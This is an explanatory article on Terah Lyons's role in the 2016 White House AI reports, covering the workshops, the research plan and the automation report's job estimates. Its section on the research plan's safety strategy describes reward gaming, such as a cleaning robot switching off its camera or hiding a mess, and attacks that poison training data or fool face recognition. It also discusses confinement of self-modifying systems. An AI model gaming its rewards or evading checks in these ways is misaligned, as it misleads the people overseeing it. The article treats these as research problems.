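# Terah Lyons and the Obama White House's 2016 AI Research Plan and Automation Report

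## The 2016 White House AI initiative and Terah Lyons's part in it

The White House Future of Artificial Intelligence Initiative was a programme of public workshops, public comment and policy reports on artificial intelligence (AI). It ran from May to December 2016, in the last year of Barack Obama's presidency, and produced three documents. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016, "the first report") surveyed the whole field, from self-driving cars to weapons, and made recommendations to federal agencies and others. The council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016, "the research plan") came out with it and set priorities for federally funded AI research. The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016, "the economy report") followed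 in December and dealt with jobs and wages. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to the US chief technology officer, helped to run the initiative, and later biographies credit her with helping to lead the whole series of reports. The evidence for that is good for the first report, thinner for the economy report and only indirect for the research plan.

Four government bodies did most of the work. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), where Lyons had worked since 2015, advises the president on science and technology. OSTP's director manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which the White House coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), a subcommittee of the NSTC, coordinates the agencies' computing research. The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the White House's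 group of economists, made the job estimates in the economy report.

### From May to December 2016

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and then deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, announced the initiative on 3 May 2016. His announcement, which the robotics site Robohub republished, promised four public workshops that would feed into a public report later that year. OSTP ended up co-hosting five. The administration also set up an NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence to follow the technology and coordinate federal work on it. Inside Privacy (2016), a legal blog, noted two of the worries in the announcement: job losses, and the difficulty of predicting and controlling AI systems. The economy report was about the first, and part of the research plan dealt with the second.

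| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and societal benefit | Stanford University |
| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
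| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

Official counts of the workshops differ. The research plan gives four, while the first report and the economy report both give five. The extra one is the Palo Alto event, which was part of the Global Entrepreneurship Summit and whose subject was not among the four OSTP had planned in May. An OSTP notice published four days after that event still gave the number as four, so the research plan's figure probably repeats the original announcement. According to the National Science and Technology Council, more than 2,000 people attended the public events in person, and more than 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online.

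That notice was the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), published in the Federal Register on 27 June. OSTP invited comments of up to 2,000 words by 22 July. The notice listed ten topics, starting with the subjects of the four planned workshops and including research gaps, scientific training, datasets and incentive prizes. An eleventh heading covered anything else. Lyons was the contact, and people who replied by post or fax had to mark their comments for her attention.

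OSTP received 161 responses from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and companies. Felten and Lyons (2016) announced the release of the responses on 6 September in a jointly signed post. The comments had some visible effect on the first report. Most respondents thought broad regulation of AI research or practice unwise at that time, and wanted agencies to adapt their existing rules. The NSTC took a similar position on products such as cars and aircraft, advising policymakers to ask first whether existing regulation dealt with a risk.

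On 15 June the new AI subcommittee directed NITRD to write the research plan, and NITRD formed a task force to do so. The task force was to pay particular attention to research that industry was unlikely to fund, and it arranged its priorities under seven strategies, one of them on safety and security. According to slides that Michael Garris, co-chair of the AI subcommittee, presented to the HPC User Forum, a high-performance computing group, the first report was drafted between May and September and the research plan between June and September. Both came out in October. NITRD's newsletter gave the plan's release date as 12 October, but the National Science and Technology Council's covering letter is dated 13 October, the day the White House held its Frontiers Conference, which included sessions on AI.

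The first report is the broadest of the three documents. It opens with a short history of AI and an explanation of machine learning, then turns to uses of AI for the public good and inside government. The chapter on regulation includes a case study of self-driving cars and drones. Later chapters cover research and the workforce, then fairness and safety, and finally international questions such as cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. The report makes 23 recommendations. The NSTC held that long-term fears about superintelligent machines should have little effect on current policy. The report gives economics only a single page, but in their covering letter John Holdren, the director of OSTP, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, promised a further report on automation and jobs "in the coming months".

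That sequel, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), appeared on 20 December. In the post announcing it, staff of five presidential offices presented it as a response to a recommendation in the first report. By then Donald Trump had won the November election and was a month from taking office.

### Who wrote the documents, and what Lyons did

Biographies of Lyons claim a large role for her in the initiative. CogX's *Terah Lyons*, a speaker's page for a London technology festival, says she co-directed it and helped to lead "a landmark series of reports". The Obama Foundation's *Terah Lyons* also calls her co-director, and describes the result as the first domestic policy strategy on machine intelligence. Stanford HAI's *Terah Lyons*, from the university's institute for human-centred AI, says she "led policy on AI and emerging technologies" at OSTP.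 An earlier biography, attached to her April 2018 testimony to Congress, is a little more modest, saying she "helped establish and direct" the initiative. Such biographies usually come from the person described or an employer, and are partly copied from one another, so their agreement is weak evidence. The lists of officials in the documents themselves are better evidence because they were drawn up at the time.

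The first report lists Felten and Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as co-chairs of the AI subcommittee, and Lyons as its executive secretary. The subcommittee wrote the report and had members from 20 departments and agencies and seven White House offices. An executive secretary normally arranges such a body's meetings and circulates drafts among its members. The title therefore puts Lyons at the centre of the work, but it does not show which passages she wrote. The acknowledgements thank staff of OSTP and other agencies without naming anyone.

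Other records from 2016 also suggest that "co-directed" is a fair description of Lyons's role in the initiative's public side. She handled the public's comments and, with Felten, signed both the September post and the White House post that launched the first report, *The Administration's Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in October. Felten, who was senior to her as deputy chief technology officer and co-chair of the subcommittee, was most likely the other co-director. According to the 2018 biography, Lyons also led White House work on bringing civil and commercial drones into US airspace and advised on automated vehicles. These are the two technologies in the first report's regulatory case study, so she may have had a hand in that chapter, although nothing in the document confirms it.

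The research plan was largely other people's work. Lynne Parker, a division director at the National Science Foundation, and Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, co-chaired the task force that wrote it. The National Science and Technology Council listed ten members and a technical coordinator under them, and thanked 17 more people who helped to write, edit or review the text. Lyons is on neither list. OSTP's member on the task force was Gregory Shannon. The plan also lists the leaders of the AI subcommittee, but it names only Felten and Garris and omits the executive secretary.

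Lyons's only documented link to the research plan is therefore that she served the subcommittee that requested it. The economy report credits both October documents to the AI subcommittee, but the research plan's covering letter and Garris's slides give a more exact account, in which the subcommittee requested the plan and the NITRD task force wrote it. Garris sat on both bodies. When a biography credits Lyons with a "series of reports", that includes the research plan only in the sense that her subcommittee commissioned it.

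The evidence of Lyons's part in the economy report is more mixed. Five senior officials signed its opening letter: Holdren and Smith again, with Jason Furman, who chaired the CEA, Cecilia Muñoz of the Domestic Policy Council and Jeffrey Zients of the National Economic Council. They credited the work to a team from their own offices and the Office of Management and Budget, without naming any of the staff. Lyons appears in a footnote that cites the September 2016 post as a source on the public outreach behind the report. The footnote shows that the report drew on the process she had helped to run, but it doesn't credit her as an author.

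The direct claim of authorship comes from *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About*, a March 2017 interview with Lyons on the government-technology news site Nextgov. Its introduction describes her as a former adviser "who co-authored the report". Lyons used "we" when she talked about developing the document and did not specify her own contribution. There is no good reason to doubt that she worked on it, since OSTP was one of the five offices that signed it, all of which also had seats on the AI subcommittee. But "co-authored" should be read to mean that she was part of a staff team. The core of the report is labour economics, and the CEA was the office with economists to do that work. Garris's slides attribute the report to OSTP alone, which gives that office more credit than the signatories did.

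### Lyons on the purpose of the economy report

The interview, given soon after Lyons left government, is also her fullest explanation of why the second report was written. She told Nextgov that the public outreach of 2016 led to the first report, and that this work persuaded the officials involved that automation and its effects on labour needed "more concerted thinking". The second report was meant to set out the opportunities and challenges, with policy recommendations, for the next administration. She called it "a sort of layup to this incoming administration", using the basketball term for an easy shot.

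The dates only partly support her account. Holdren and Smith had promised the follow-up on 12 October, nearly four weeks before the election, so nobody can have planned it as advice to Trump in particular. The election result changed who would read it. The officials who signed the report in December wrote of a challenge "for the next Administration and its successors" and called for "aggressive policy action" to help workers who lost out. They were handing the report to a president-elect of the other party.

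Nextgov asked Lyons whether other countries were further ahead in protecting people who lost their jobs to machines. She answered cautiously that policy in this area was young and that large, dramatic effects had not yet shown up, though they might still come. She mentioned Finland, which had just begun a trial of a universal basic income, a regular payment that people receive whether or not they work. She thought governments should test such ideas on a small scale before adopting them widely, and that a Finnish success might not carry over to the United States, with its federal system and more varied population. Her answer supports running American pilots without endorsing or rejecting basic income itself.

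As an example of what business could do if the White House did not act, Lyons pointed to companies that retrain their own workers for the jobs they are creating. She added that academics and the private sector should think harder about how automation might affect parts of the country that usually get little attention. Company retraining reaches only people who still have an employer, while much of the economy report concerns people who have lost theirs. This limit did not come up in the interview.

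She was blunter about the new administration. Trump had not yet appointed a director of OSTP, a chief technology officer or a chair of the CEA, and she said that until he did, she could not tell whether automation was "a priority for them at all". Vacancies two months into a presidency are weak evidence of a government's intentions, but these meant that three of the five officials who had signed the economy report had no permanent successor to take it up.

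In *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, Lyons (2018) addressed a House subcommittee on behalf of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft had founded. She did not discuss the 2016 documents, but the Partnership's first three working groups covered the same subjects: AI and labour, AI in safety-critical settings such as healthcare and transport, and fairness and accountability.

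Lyons was the Partnership's founding executive director. She joined JPMorgan Chase in January 2024, according to MIT Technology Review's *Terah Lyons*. As of 2026, the bank's *Our Team* lists her as managing director and global head of artificial intelligence and data policy.

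## The October 2016 research plan and its recommendations on AI safety

The research plan starts from the economic argument that basic research is often a public good, meaning that people can benefit from it whether or not they have paid for it. A company pays the whole cost of its discoveries but shares the benefit with its competitors and the public, so companies do less basic research than society would want. The task force under Lynne Parker and Jason Matheny assumed that industry would keep increasing its spending on AI but would still neglect work with no clear near-term profit. In the plan, the National Science and Technology Council therefore advised the government to concentrate on long-term research and on fields outside the consumer market, such as public health, criminal justice and environmental protection.

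The plan uses Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, as one of its examples. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for a programme to build software assistants for military users and pressed for commercial versions. Siri Inc. started in 2007 to sell the technology, and Apple bought the company in 2010. This fits the argument, since private money took over from public money once the risky early work had produced something to sell. But it is only one case, and DARPA had a member on the task force.

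The National Science and Technology Council reported that the federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015. In the first report, the council gave a preliminary estimate of $1.2 billion for 2016. It also cited economic studies suggesting that the country's total research spending was only a quarter to a half of the best level for growth. Those studies support a bigger overall research budget but don't show how much of it should go to AI. The council did not report how much of the $1.1 billion went to AI safety.

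### Seven strategies and two recommendations

The seven strategies are, in short:

1. Invest in long-term AI research.
2. Develop ways for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and social implications of AI.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing.
6. Measure AI technologies with standards and benchmarks.
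7. Find out how many AI researchers the country needs.

The first of the plan's two recommendations was for federal agencies to work through NITRD, the computing research programme, on a framework for carrying out the first six strategies together. NITRD had no working group for AI at the time, and the task force suggested forming one. The second recommendation was for NITRD to study the supply of AI researchers.

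The plan was narrower than its title suggests. In their covering letter, the heads of NITRD told agencies that they would keep following their own missions and budgets, and that the National Science and Technology Council was not setting their research agendas. The task force also made no policy on the use of AI. For the effects on jobs, it referred readers to a CEA "report" that was actually a speech Jason Furman gave in New York in July.

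The plan's safety recommendations cover what scientists should study. Strategy 4 opens with a demanding standard, that people need assurance that a system is safe before it is widely used, but the plan gave no agency the power to enforce this standard on developers.

### Why AI systems are hard to make safe

Under Strategy 4 the National Science and Technology Council listed four sources of difficulty:

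- Complex environments. A system may meet more situations than anyone can test, including some that its designers never considered. A self-driving car, for instance, has to cope with a great many dangerous events, each of them rare.
- Emergent behaviour. A system that goes on learning after its release may change in ways that nobody supervised. A warehouse robot could learn a faster route that happens to cross a walkway.
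- Goal misspecification. Programmers may fail to put what they want into instructions. If they reward a cleaning robot for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by switching off its camera.
- Human interaction. Safety may depend on how people respond. A driver who has come to rely on an automated car may be slow to take back the wheel.

The task force credited this list to a March 2015 presentation on the Defense Department's work on autonomous systems. Military engineers had already encountered these problems in vehicles and other machines, so the safety strategy did not depend on any belief about superintelligent AI.

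### Four near-term research areas

Strategy 4 then called for more investment in five research areas, four of which dealt with systems that already existed or soon would.

Explainability means that a system can give people the reasons for its results. Many systems could not, especially those that use deep learning, a method that passes data through many layers of simple computing units. The National Science and Technology Council gave the example of a doctor who has to justify a diagnosis. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, are easy to follow but usually less accurate, and the task force wanted systems that could explain themselves without losing accuracy. As the council had noted in the first report, nothing in a trained model is hidden, but it may contain hundreds of millions of adjustable numbers, too many for a person to interpret. So any usable explanation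 must leave most of them out. The task force did not ask how to tell an accurate explanation from one that only sounds convincing.

The passage on trust is less definite. According to the task force, people tend to trust complex systems, such as the manual controls of a car, that are transparent, credible, auditable and reliable, and that let the user recover control. It says designers need to build accurate systems with clear interfaces, and operators need proper training. The advice is sensible but poses few research questions. It also overlooks the danger that users will trust a system more than it deserves.

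Engineers verify a system by showing that it meets its formal specification, and validate it by showing that it meets its users' needs. An automatic braking system might meet every written requirement for stopping distance but fail validation because it stops the car for shadows. The task force wanted new ways to detect that an AI system is malfunctioning, find the cause and fix the problem. Systems that run unattended for long periods might have to do this themselves.

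The plan's example is a poor fit for a passage about how to check software. NASA's Ames Research Center built the Inductive Monitoring System in 2003 to learn the normal pattern of a machine's sensor readings and flag departures from it. NASA used it on the space shuttle and the International Space Station. In a later test on a military transport plane, Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 and quickly recovered ten times as much through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays. These are good results for monitoring machinery, but we can learn little from them about how to check the monitoring software itself.

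The National Science and Technology Council singled out adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can make AI systems fail, as a security concern. An attacker may contaminate a system's training data, alter its algorithm or change an object slightly so that the system no longer recognises it. The task force mentioned prosthetics that fool face recognition. It also asked for research on using AI for defence, citing a DARPA contest in which programs analysed and countered cyberattacks without human help. This is the most concrete of the four near-term passages because it describes specific attacks that researchers could reproduce and try to prevent.

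### Self-improving systems and value alignment

The fifth research area is long-term safety and value alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what people intend and value. The task force gave it two sentences. In the first, it said that AI systems may eventually be capable of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself. This would undermine ordinary testing, because a system could rewrite itself after engineers had approved it, and each new version could shape the next.

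In the second sentence, the National Science and Technology Council asked for four lines of research:

- Self-monitoring architectures would check whether a system still behaves in keeping with its designers' original goals.
- Confinement strategies would prevent the release of a system while people are evaluating it, for example by keeping it on computers with no outside connection.
- Value learning would let a system infer what its users want, so that programmers need not write out a complete set of goals in advance.
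- Value frameworks "provably resistant to self-modification" would come with a mathematical proof that the system cannot change its values when it changes the rest of its software.

Value learning addresses misspecified goals, while the other three guard against a system that changes or misbehaves. These approaches can conflict. If a system has learned the wrong values, a framework that resists modification will preserve the mistake. Designers would need to let people correct the system's values without letting the system change them itself. Confinement has a similar gap, since it helps only if evaluators can recognise a dangerous system. The task force discussed neither problem because its two sentences on the subject left no room.

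A footnote to Strategy 4 cites work ranging from practical engineering to the possibility of catastrophe. It lists "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a June 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, and "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence", by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark. It also lists Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz's article on the rise of concerns about AI, and Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy's survey of responses to "catastrophic AGI risk". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across the full range of mental tasks.

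"Concrete Problems" had more influence on the first report. Amodei spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop in June, and the National Science and Technology Council reprinted the paper's list of five problems, each illustrated with a cleaning robot. The robot should not knock over a vase to clean faster, and it should not cheat on its reward by covering up a mess. It has to respect people's wishes, such as which stray objects to keep, even when they cannot constantly check its work. It must not experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits it learned in a factory may be dangerous in an office. Researchers can build and test small versions of these problems, which is harder with a machine that rewrites itself. The plan would have been more useful to grantmakers if the list had been in the text instead of a footnote.

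### Ethics by design and the supply of researchers

Strategy 3 also concerns values, but in systems that make decisions about people. The National Science and Technology Council wanted researchers to learn to design AI that is fair, transparent and accountable from the start. The first report uses an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt to show that good intentions are not enough. A model used to detect false names may learn that an unusual first name is suspicious, and then wrongly flag members of a small ethnic group whose names are rare in the data, even if nobody involved is prejudiced.

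The task force set out several designs for ethical AI without choosing among them. In one, a separate monitoring program judges the actions of the main system. Another puts logical constraints on what the system can do. A third relies on safety engineering to prevent harm, for which the task force cited a paper by Yampolskiy whose title calls machine ethics "a wrong approach". The task force also suggested training systems on examples of hard moral cases labelled with the preferred behaviour. It admitted that ethical principles are vague and vary between cultures, but did not say who should decide which behaviour to prefer. The value learning in Strategy 4 raises the same question, because a system must infer the wishes of users who may disagree.

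In Strategy 7, the National Science and Technology Council used "workforce" to mean AI researchers, not people who lose their jobs to machines. Press reports described a shortage of researchers, with technology companies hiring away university staff and students, but the government had no official figures. The task force asked for studies of supply and demand, routes into the field, and the field's diversity. It mentioned retraining only as a possible source of new AI researchers.

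### Superintelligence in the first report

The request for research on self-improving machines seems to clash with the first report, in which the National Science and Technology Council concluded that worries about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". The council expected general AI to be at least decades away, and added in a footnote that runaway growth of machine intelligence might not be possible.

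Its main argument did not depend on that forecast, because the council held that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for distant risks was to deal with present ones, such as failures of security, privacy and safety, while funding studies of "longer-term capabilities and how their challenges might be managed". The two documents are consistent, since the first report made an exception for research and the plan described some of the research that the exception covers.

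They differ in emphasis, though, and the plan exposes a weakness in the argument. Much of Strategy 4 is useful however AI develops, since a hospital needs explainable and secure software now. But a value framework that survives self-modification is worth little unless self-modifying systems arrive, so policy should depend partly on how likely and how near such systems are. The "almost" in the council's argument applies to this part of the research budget, and neither document indicates how large it should be.

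The forecast was less certain than the council's wording implied. The first report claimed a consensus among private-sector experts, but the National Science and Technology Council cited a survey in which half of AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, 24 years away. The council acknowledged that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely been more accurate than a coin toss. To its credit, it recommended that the AI subcommittee watch for milestones on the way to general AI and report them to senior officials, which would have given the government a reason to revisit its position.

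Neither document contains a separate recommendation to fund long-term safety research. The first report's Recommendation 13 is for the government to prioritize basic and long-term AI research in general. Its Recommendation 19 is for AI and safety professionals and their societies to work toward "a mature field of AI safety engineering". The plan's first recommendation covers safety only as one of six strategies.

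### Reactions, and the missing budget

People who worried about advanced AI were nonetheless pleased. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the subject, had sent OSTP a submission over the summer. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the first report "very promising" and quoted the line about investing in research on longer-term capabilities. Barack Obama had a different emphasis, saying in a *Wired* interview quoted by Robohub that most people were worrying about losing their jobs to machines, not about the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence would rapidly surpass ours.

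The plan attracted less notice. Popular Science's *The White House Sizes Up The Future Of Artificial Intelligence* covered both documents the day they came out and judged that together they gave a comprehensive view. A month later, the Computing Research Association's *Thoughts from White House Frontier's Conference* (2016) said the plan had "received less press" than the first report, and mostly reproduced the plan's summary. The association was a friendly audience, since many of its members depend on federal grants.

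The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, was more critical. It thought the October documents were good on the technology but weak on the companies developing it, and therefore weak on how AI would come into use. The criticism matters for the plan because a government has to know what industry is already doing before it can fund what industry will not. The task force assumed a gap in private research without measuring it. Some private research on AI safety already existed, since "Concrete Problems" came mostly from researchers at Google and OpenAI.

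A more basic objection is that the plan had no budget or deadlines. It also assigned none of the research to a particular agency, so an agency could neglect safety without breaking any commitment. In the task force's defence, Congress and the agencies control research budgets, and the task force had only four months, which it spent gathering agencies' spending data, public comments and published research. The National Science and Technology Council left funding to the implementation framework, remarking that "funding programs may need to be established", but it set no date for the framework.

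Parker assessed the results in 2022, when she left government after working on AI policy under three presidents. She told Federal News Network that agencies were "acting on these reports", had built up their capacity in AI and had made "good progress" in all seven areas. By her account, the plan worked as a shared list of priorities that agencies followed with their own money, which was its intended purpose. The council thought the list worth revising in 2019 and 2023. However, Parker was assessing her own work and gave no measure of progress on safety. The interview also links the burst of federal activity she described to the 2019 revision, not the original.

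Under Trump, the White House reported that spending on unclassified federal research on AI and related technologies had grown by more than 40% since 2015, which would take it above $1.5 billion. It is unclear how much of that growth, if any, resulted from the plan. Some of it came before the plan, as the estimate for 2016 shows, and a field advancing so quickly would probably have attracted more money anyway. The total also combines safety with other AI research, so it doesn't show whether agencies funded any of the long-term work in Strategy 4.

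## The December 2016 report on automation, jobs and wages

The research plan's task force left the effects of AI on jobs to the White House economists, who covered them in the economy report. In that report, the White House argued that AI would make the country more productive, that a minority might collect most of the gains, and that laws and institutions would largely determine how widely those gains were shared.

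Productivity means output per hour of work. When machines cut the hours needed to make something, people can have more goods or more leisure, and over long periods average wages have tended to rise with productivity. The share of American workers with jobs in agriculture fell from almost half in 1870 to less than 2% by 2016, when the country produced more food than it consumed. The economists wanted more growth of this kind because American productivity growth had slowed from 2.5% a year in the decade after 1995 to 1% a year in the decade after that. AI had not yet made much difference to these figures, and Jason Furman's biggest worry about it was "that we do not have enough" of it.

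However, averages don't show individual losses. Workers who lose their jobs when a plant closes or a company moves away still earn at least 10% less a decade later. Since the late 1970s, the share of national income going to the bottom 90% of American households had also fallen from two thirds to about half.

The White House compared the United States with other rich countries to show that technology alone did not cause this. Those countries had adopted much the same technology, but their inequality had risen less, and most had kept a larger share of men of prime working age in the labour force. Other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also spent an average of 0.6% of national output on helping people find and train for new jobs, against 0.1% in the United States. The comparison is good evidence that institutions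 matter, but weaker evidence for any one remedy, because these countries also differ in their unions, schools and minimum wages.

### Skill-biased and superstar-biased change

Skill-biased technical change raises demand for more skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. Computers had this effect in the late 20th century. They took over routine work from filing clerks and switchboard operators, and made people who solve problems for a living more productive. Employers then paid graduates more, which widened the income gap. In the 19th century, technical change had often favored less skilled workers, because factory machines allowed them to replace craftsmen, and some English weavers smashed the looms in response.

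The White House expected AI to continue the computer-age pattern for the next decade or so. But its economists also described an opposing financial incentive to build tools that did part of graduates' work. Companies develop the technology that pays best, and graduates had become expensive by 2016. Tax software, for example, already let less qualified staff do some of accountants' work. The economists treated this incentive as a complication and still forecast that low-paid workers would suffer most.

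The report's more extreme case was "superstar-biased" change, an idea from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book *The Second Machine Age*. Markets in information technology often have one or two big winners, since a company can copy a successful program for millions of customers at little cost. The gains might then go to a much smaller group than skilled workers, mainly the owners of a few companies. A text box called "The End of Work?" described a further possibility, that production would hardly need human labour and society would have to find some way other than wages to distribute income. The White House called this speculative, and thought the most plausible outcome was higher wages and more leisure for a wide range of workers.

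### Why the estimates ran from 9% to 47%

The economy report cites estimates that automation threatened between 9% and 47% of jobs over the next decade or two. The higher figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). Working with machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labeled 70 occupations 1 if computers could do all of their tasks and 0 if not. They then took nine ratings from a Labor Department database to describe how much each occupation depends on abilities that machines lacked, such as dexterity, originality and persuasion. They fitted a statistical model to predict the labels from these ratings and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. Those with a probability above 0.7 counted as high risk, and they employed 47% of American workers.

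When Frey and Osborne trained the model on half of the 70 occupations, it predicted the labels of the other half well. This shows that the labels were consistent, but whether they were correct could only be known later. Some of the model's estimates also contradicted the labels. According to the American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, the researchers had labelled restaurant servers as safe, but the model gave them a 94% chance of automation. Frey and Osborne regarded such changes as corrections of probable mistakes. They also stressed that they were judging whether jobs could technically be automated, and did not try to estimate how many jobs employers would automate.

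The 9% comes from a study for the OECD, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), in which Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn objected that machines replace people at particular tasks, and that two people with the same job title may do different tasks. Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation for bookkeeping clerks at 98%, but only 24% of these clerks work without group work or face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate. Frey and Osborne put shop assistants at 92%, but only 4% of them work without either.

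Arntz and colleagues reused Frey and Osborne's probabilities instead of asking experts to rate tasks again. They matched these probabilities to American workers in an international survey, then estimated how the probability varied with the tasks each worker reported and with education, income and other characteristics. This gave each worker a separate score. With the same 70% cut-off, only 9% of American workers were at high risk.

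Part of the gap is due to the cut-off. Frey and Osborne's probabilities bunch near the two extremes, while the workers' scores lie closer to the middle. Someone whose score drops from 75% to 65% leaves the high-risk group, although the job is barely safer. More seriously, both figures depend on the same 70 judgements about what computers could do. If those judgements were wrong, the true figure could easily lie outside the range.

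The White House said that shrinking and closing businesses eliminated about 6% of American jobs every three months, while other businesses created slightly more. It thought the economy could absorb even large job losses if they came slowly and were not concentrated in a few occupations whose workers had no other jobs to move to.

### The figures by hourly wage

The CEA used Frey and Osborne's probabilities to show who was most at risk. In the text of the economy report, the White House wrote that 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31% of jobs paying $20 to $40 and 4% of jobs paying more. The accompanying chart also refers to shares of jobs in its title, but its axis is labeled "Median Probability of Automation".

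The axis is right. The same numbers had appeared ten months earlier in the Council of Economic Advisers' *Technology and Innovation* (2016), a chapter of the president's annual economic report. The economists explained there that they had matched each occupation's probability to its median hourly wage and taken the median probability in each of the three wage bands, which gave 0.83, 0.31 and 0.04.

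The difference matters most in the middle band. If every occupation there had a probability of 31%, the median would be 31%, but none of the jobs would be at high risk. The 83% figure describes what machines might be able to do in a typical low-paid occupation, without considering whether they would be cheap enough or legal. It is not the chance that a particular worker will be replaced, although the Washington Examiner's *White House* (2016) reported it that way when the figures first came out.

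The mistake does not affect the order of the three bands, and the OECD study showed a similar pattern. Arntz and colleagues estimated true shares of workers, and found that 44% of American workers who had not finished high school held highly automatable jobs, compared with 1% of those with a bachelor's degree.

### The driving jobs

The CEA also made its own estimate that automated vehicles would threaten or substantially alter between 2.2 and 3.1 million American jobs. Its economists selected occupations that consist mainly of driving and weighted each by the share of its jobs at risk. School-bus drivers received a low weight because they also look after children, while long-distance bus drivers received a higher one because driving makes up more of their work.

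| Occupation | Jobs in May 2015 | Weight | Jobs threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-truck drivers | 1,678,280 | 0.8–1.0 | 1,342,620–1,678,280 |
| Light-truck and delivery drivers | 826,510 | 0.2–0.6 | 165,300–495,910 |
| School and special-needs bus drivers | 505,560 | 0.3–0.4 | 151,670–202,220 |
| Self-employed drivers for ride services | 364,000 | 0.9–1.0 | 328,000–364,000 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 180,960 | 0.6–1.0 | 108,580–180,960 |
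| City and intercity bus drivers | 168,620 | 0.6–1.0 | 101,170–168,620 |
| **Total** | **3,723,930** | | **2,196,940–3,089,990** |

Heavy trucks account for more than half of the total. Multiplying 1,678,280 jobs by 0.8 gives about 1.34 million, and a weight of 1.0 puts all 1.68 million at risk. The result therefore depends heavily on the judgement that at least four in five of these jobs consist of work a self-driving truck could take over. The CEA based its weights on job descriptions, case studies and surveys of the technology, but did not show how it reached each one. The top weight for heavy trucks also seems too high, since drivers may have to unload, according to the report's own description of the job.

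The total leaves out any new jobs and includes some that would change without disappearing, so it is not a forecast of net job losses. Cheaper transport would lower prices, so people might buy more goods, and shops and warehouses might hire more staff. In a later study of automated vehicles, the Council of Economic Advisers (2019) concluded that the effect on employment depends largely on how strongly demand responds to lower prices. Other omissions make the estimate too low. Drivers who lose their jobs would compete for work elsewhere and could push down other people's wages, and roadside restaurants would lose customers. The White House warned that the change might take years or decades.

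Even so, the truck and delivery drivers in the calculation had a lot to lose. They earned more than other workers with the same education, and without retraining they might not find another job that paid as well.

### What the White House proposed

The White House grouped its proposals into three strategies: develop AI for its benefits, educate and train people for future jobs, and help workers through the transition while strengthening their position. It acknowledged that most of the measures would be worthwhile even without AI. The Obama administration had already proposed many of them.

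The report repeated the case for federal research under its first strategy. It also called for a more diverse AI workforce and for using AI to improve defences against cyberattacks and fraud. The strategy included competition policy because a large company that holds most of the customer data in a market might use AI to keep new rivals out.

The report's most ambitious proposals were for job training. The main federal training programme cost about $3 billion a year and trained about 175,000 people. The White House suggested a sixfold increase to $18 billion, which would match Germany's spending as a share of GDP and pay for another 2.5 million people a year. That estimate assumes that all the new money goes directly to training at $6,000 a person. The existing programme spent around $17,000 for each person it trained, partly because it also paid for other services, so the number of extra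 people trained would probably be lower. Other proposals included better preschools, two free years of community college and more apprenticeships.

The third strategy offered the most specific help to people who lost their jobs. Fewer than one in three unemployed Americans received unemployment insurance. The White House wanted every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits, with up to 52 more in states where unemployment was high or rising quickly. It also wanted to support work-sharing, in which an employer cuts everyone's hours instead of laying off some staff, and unemployment insurance makes up part of the lost pay.

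Wage insurance would replace up to half the lost wages of displaced workers who took a lower-paid job. A driver who went from $24 an hour to $18 could receive up to $3 an hour. It was meant to get people back to work before long unemployment made them harder to hire. Experienced workers had the most to gain, because those with more than 20 years in their old job typically earned nearly a quarter less in the next one.

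To improve workers' bargaining power, the White House proposed a higher minimum wage and stronger legal protection for people organising unions. It also defended a new rule extending overtime pay to 4.2 million more workers, although a court had already suspended the rule. If AI moved income from workers to owners, higher taxes on capital gains and inheritances would recover some of it.

Universal basic income, a popular idea, was missing from the list. The economy report includes part of a speech in which Furman opposed replacing the existing safety net with it. He expected the main difficulty to be matching people with new jobs, and objected to a policy based on "giving up on the possibility of workers' remaining employed". Lyons was more open to basic income, and favoured small trials of it when Nextgov interviewed her three months later.

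### Too alarmed or too cautious

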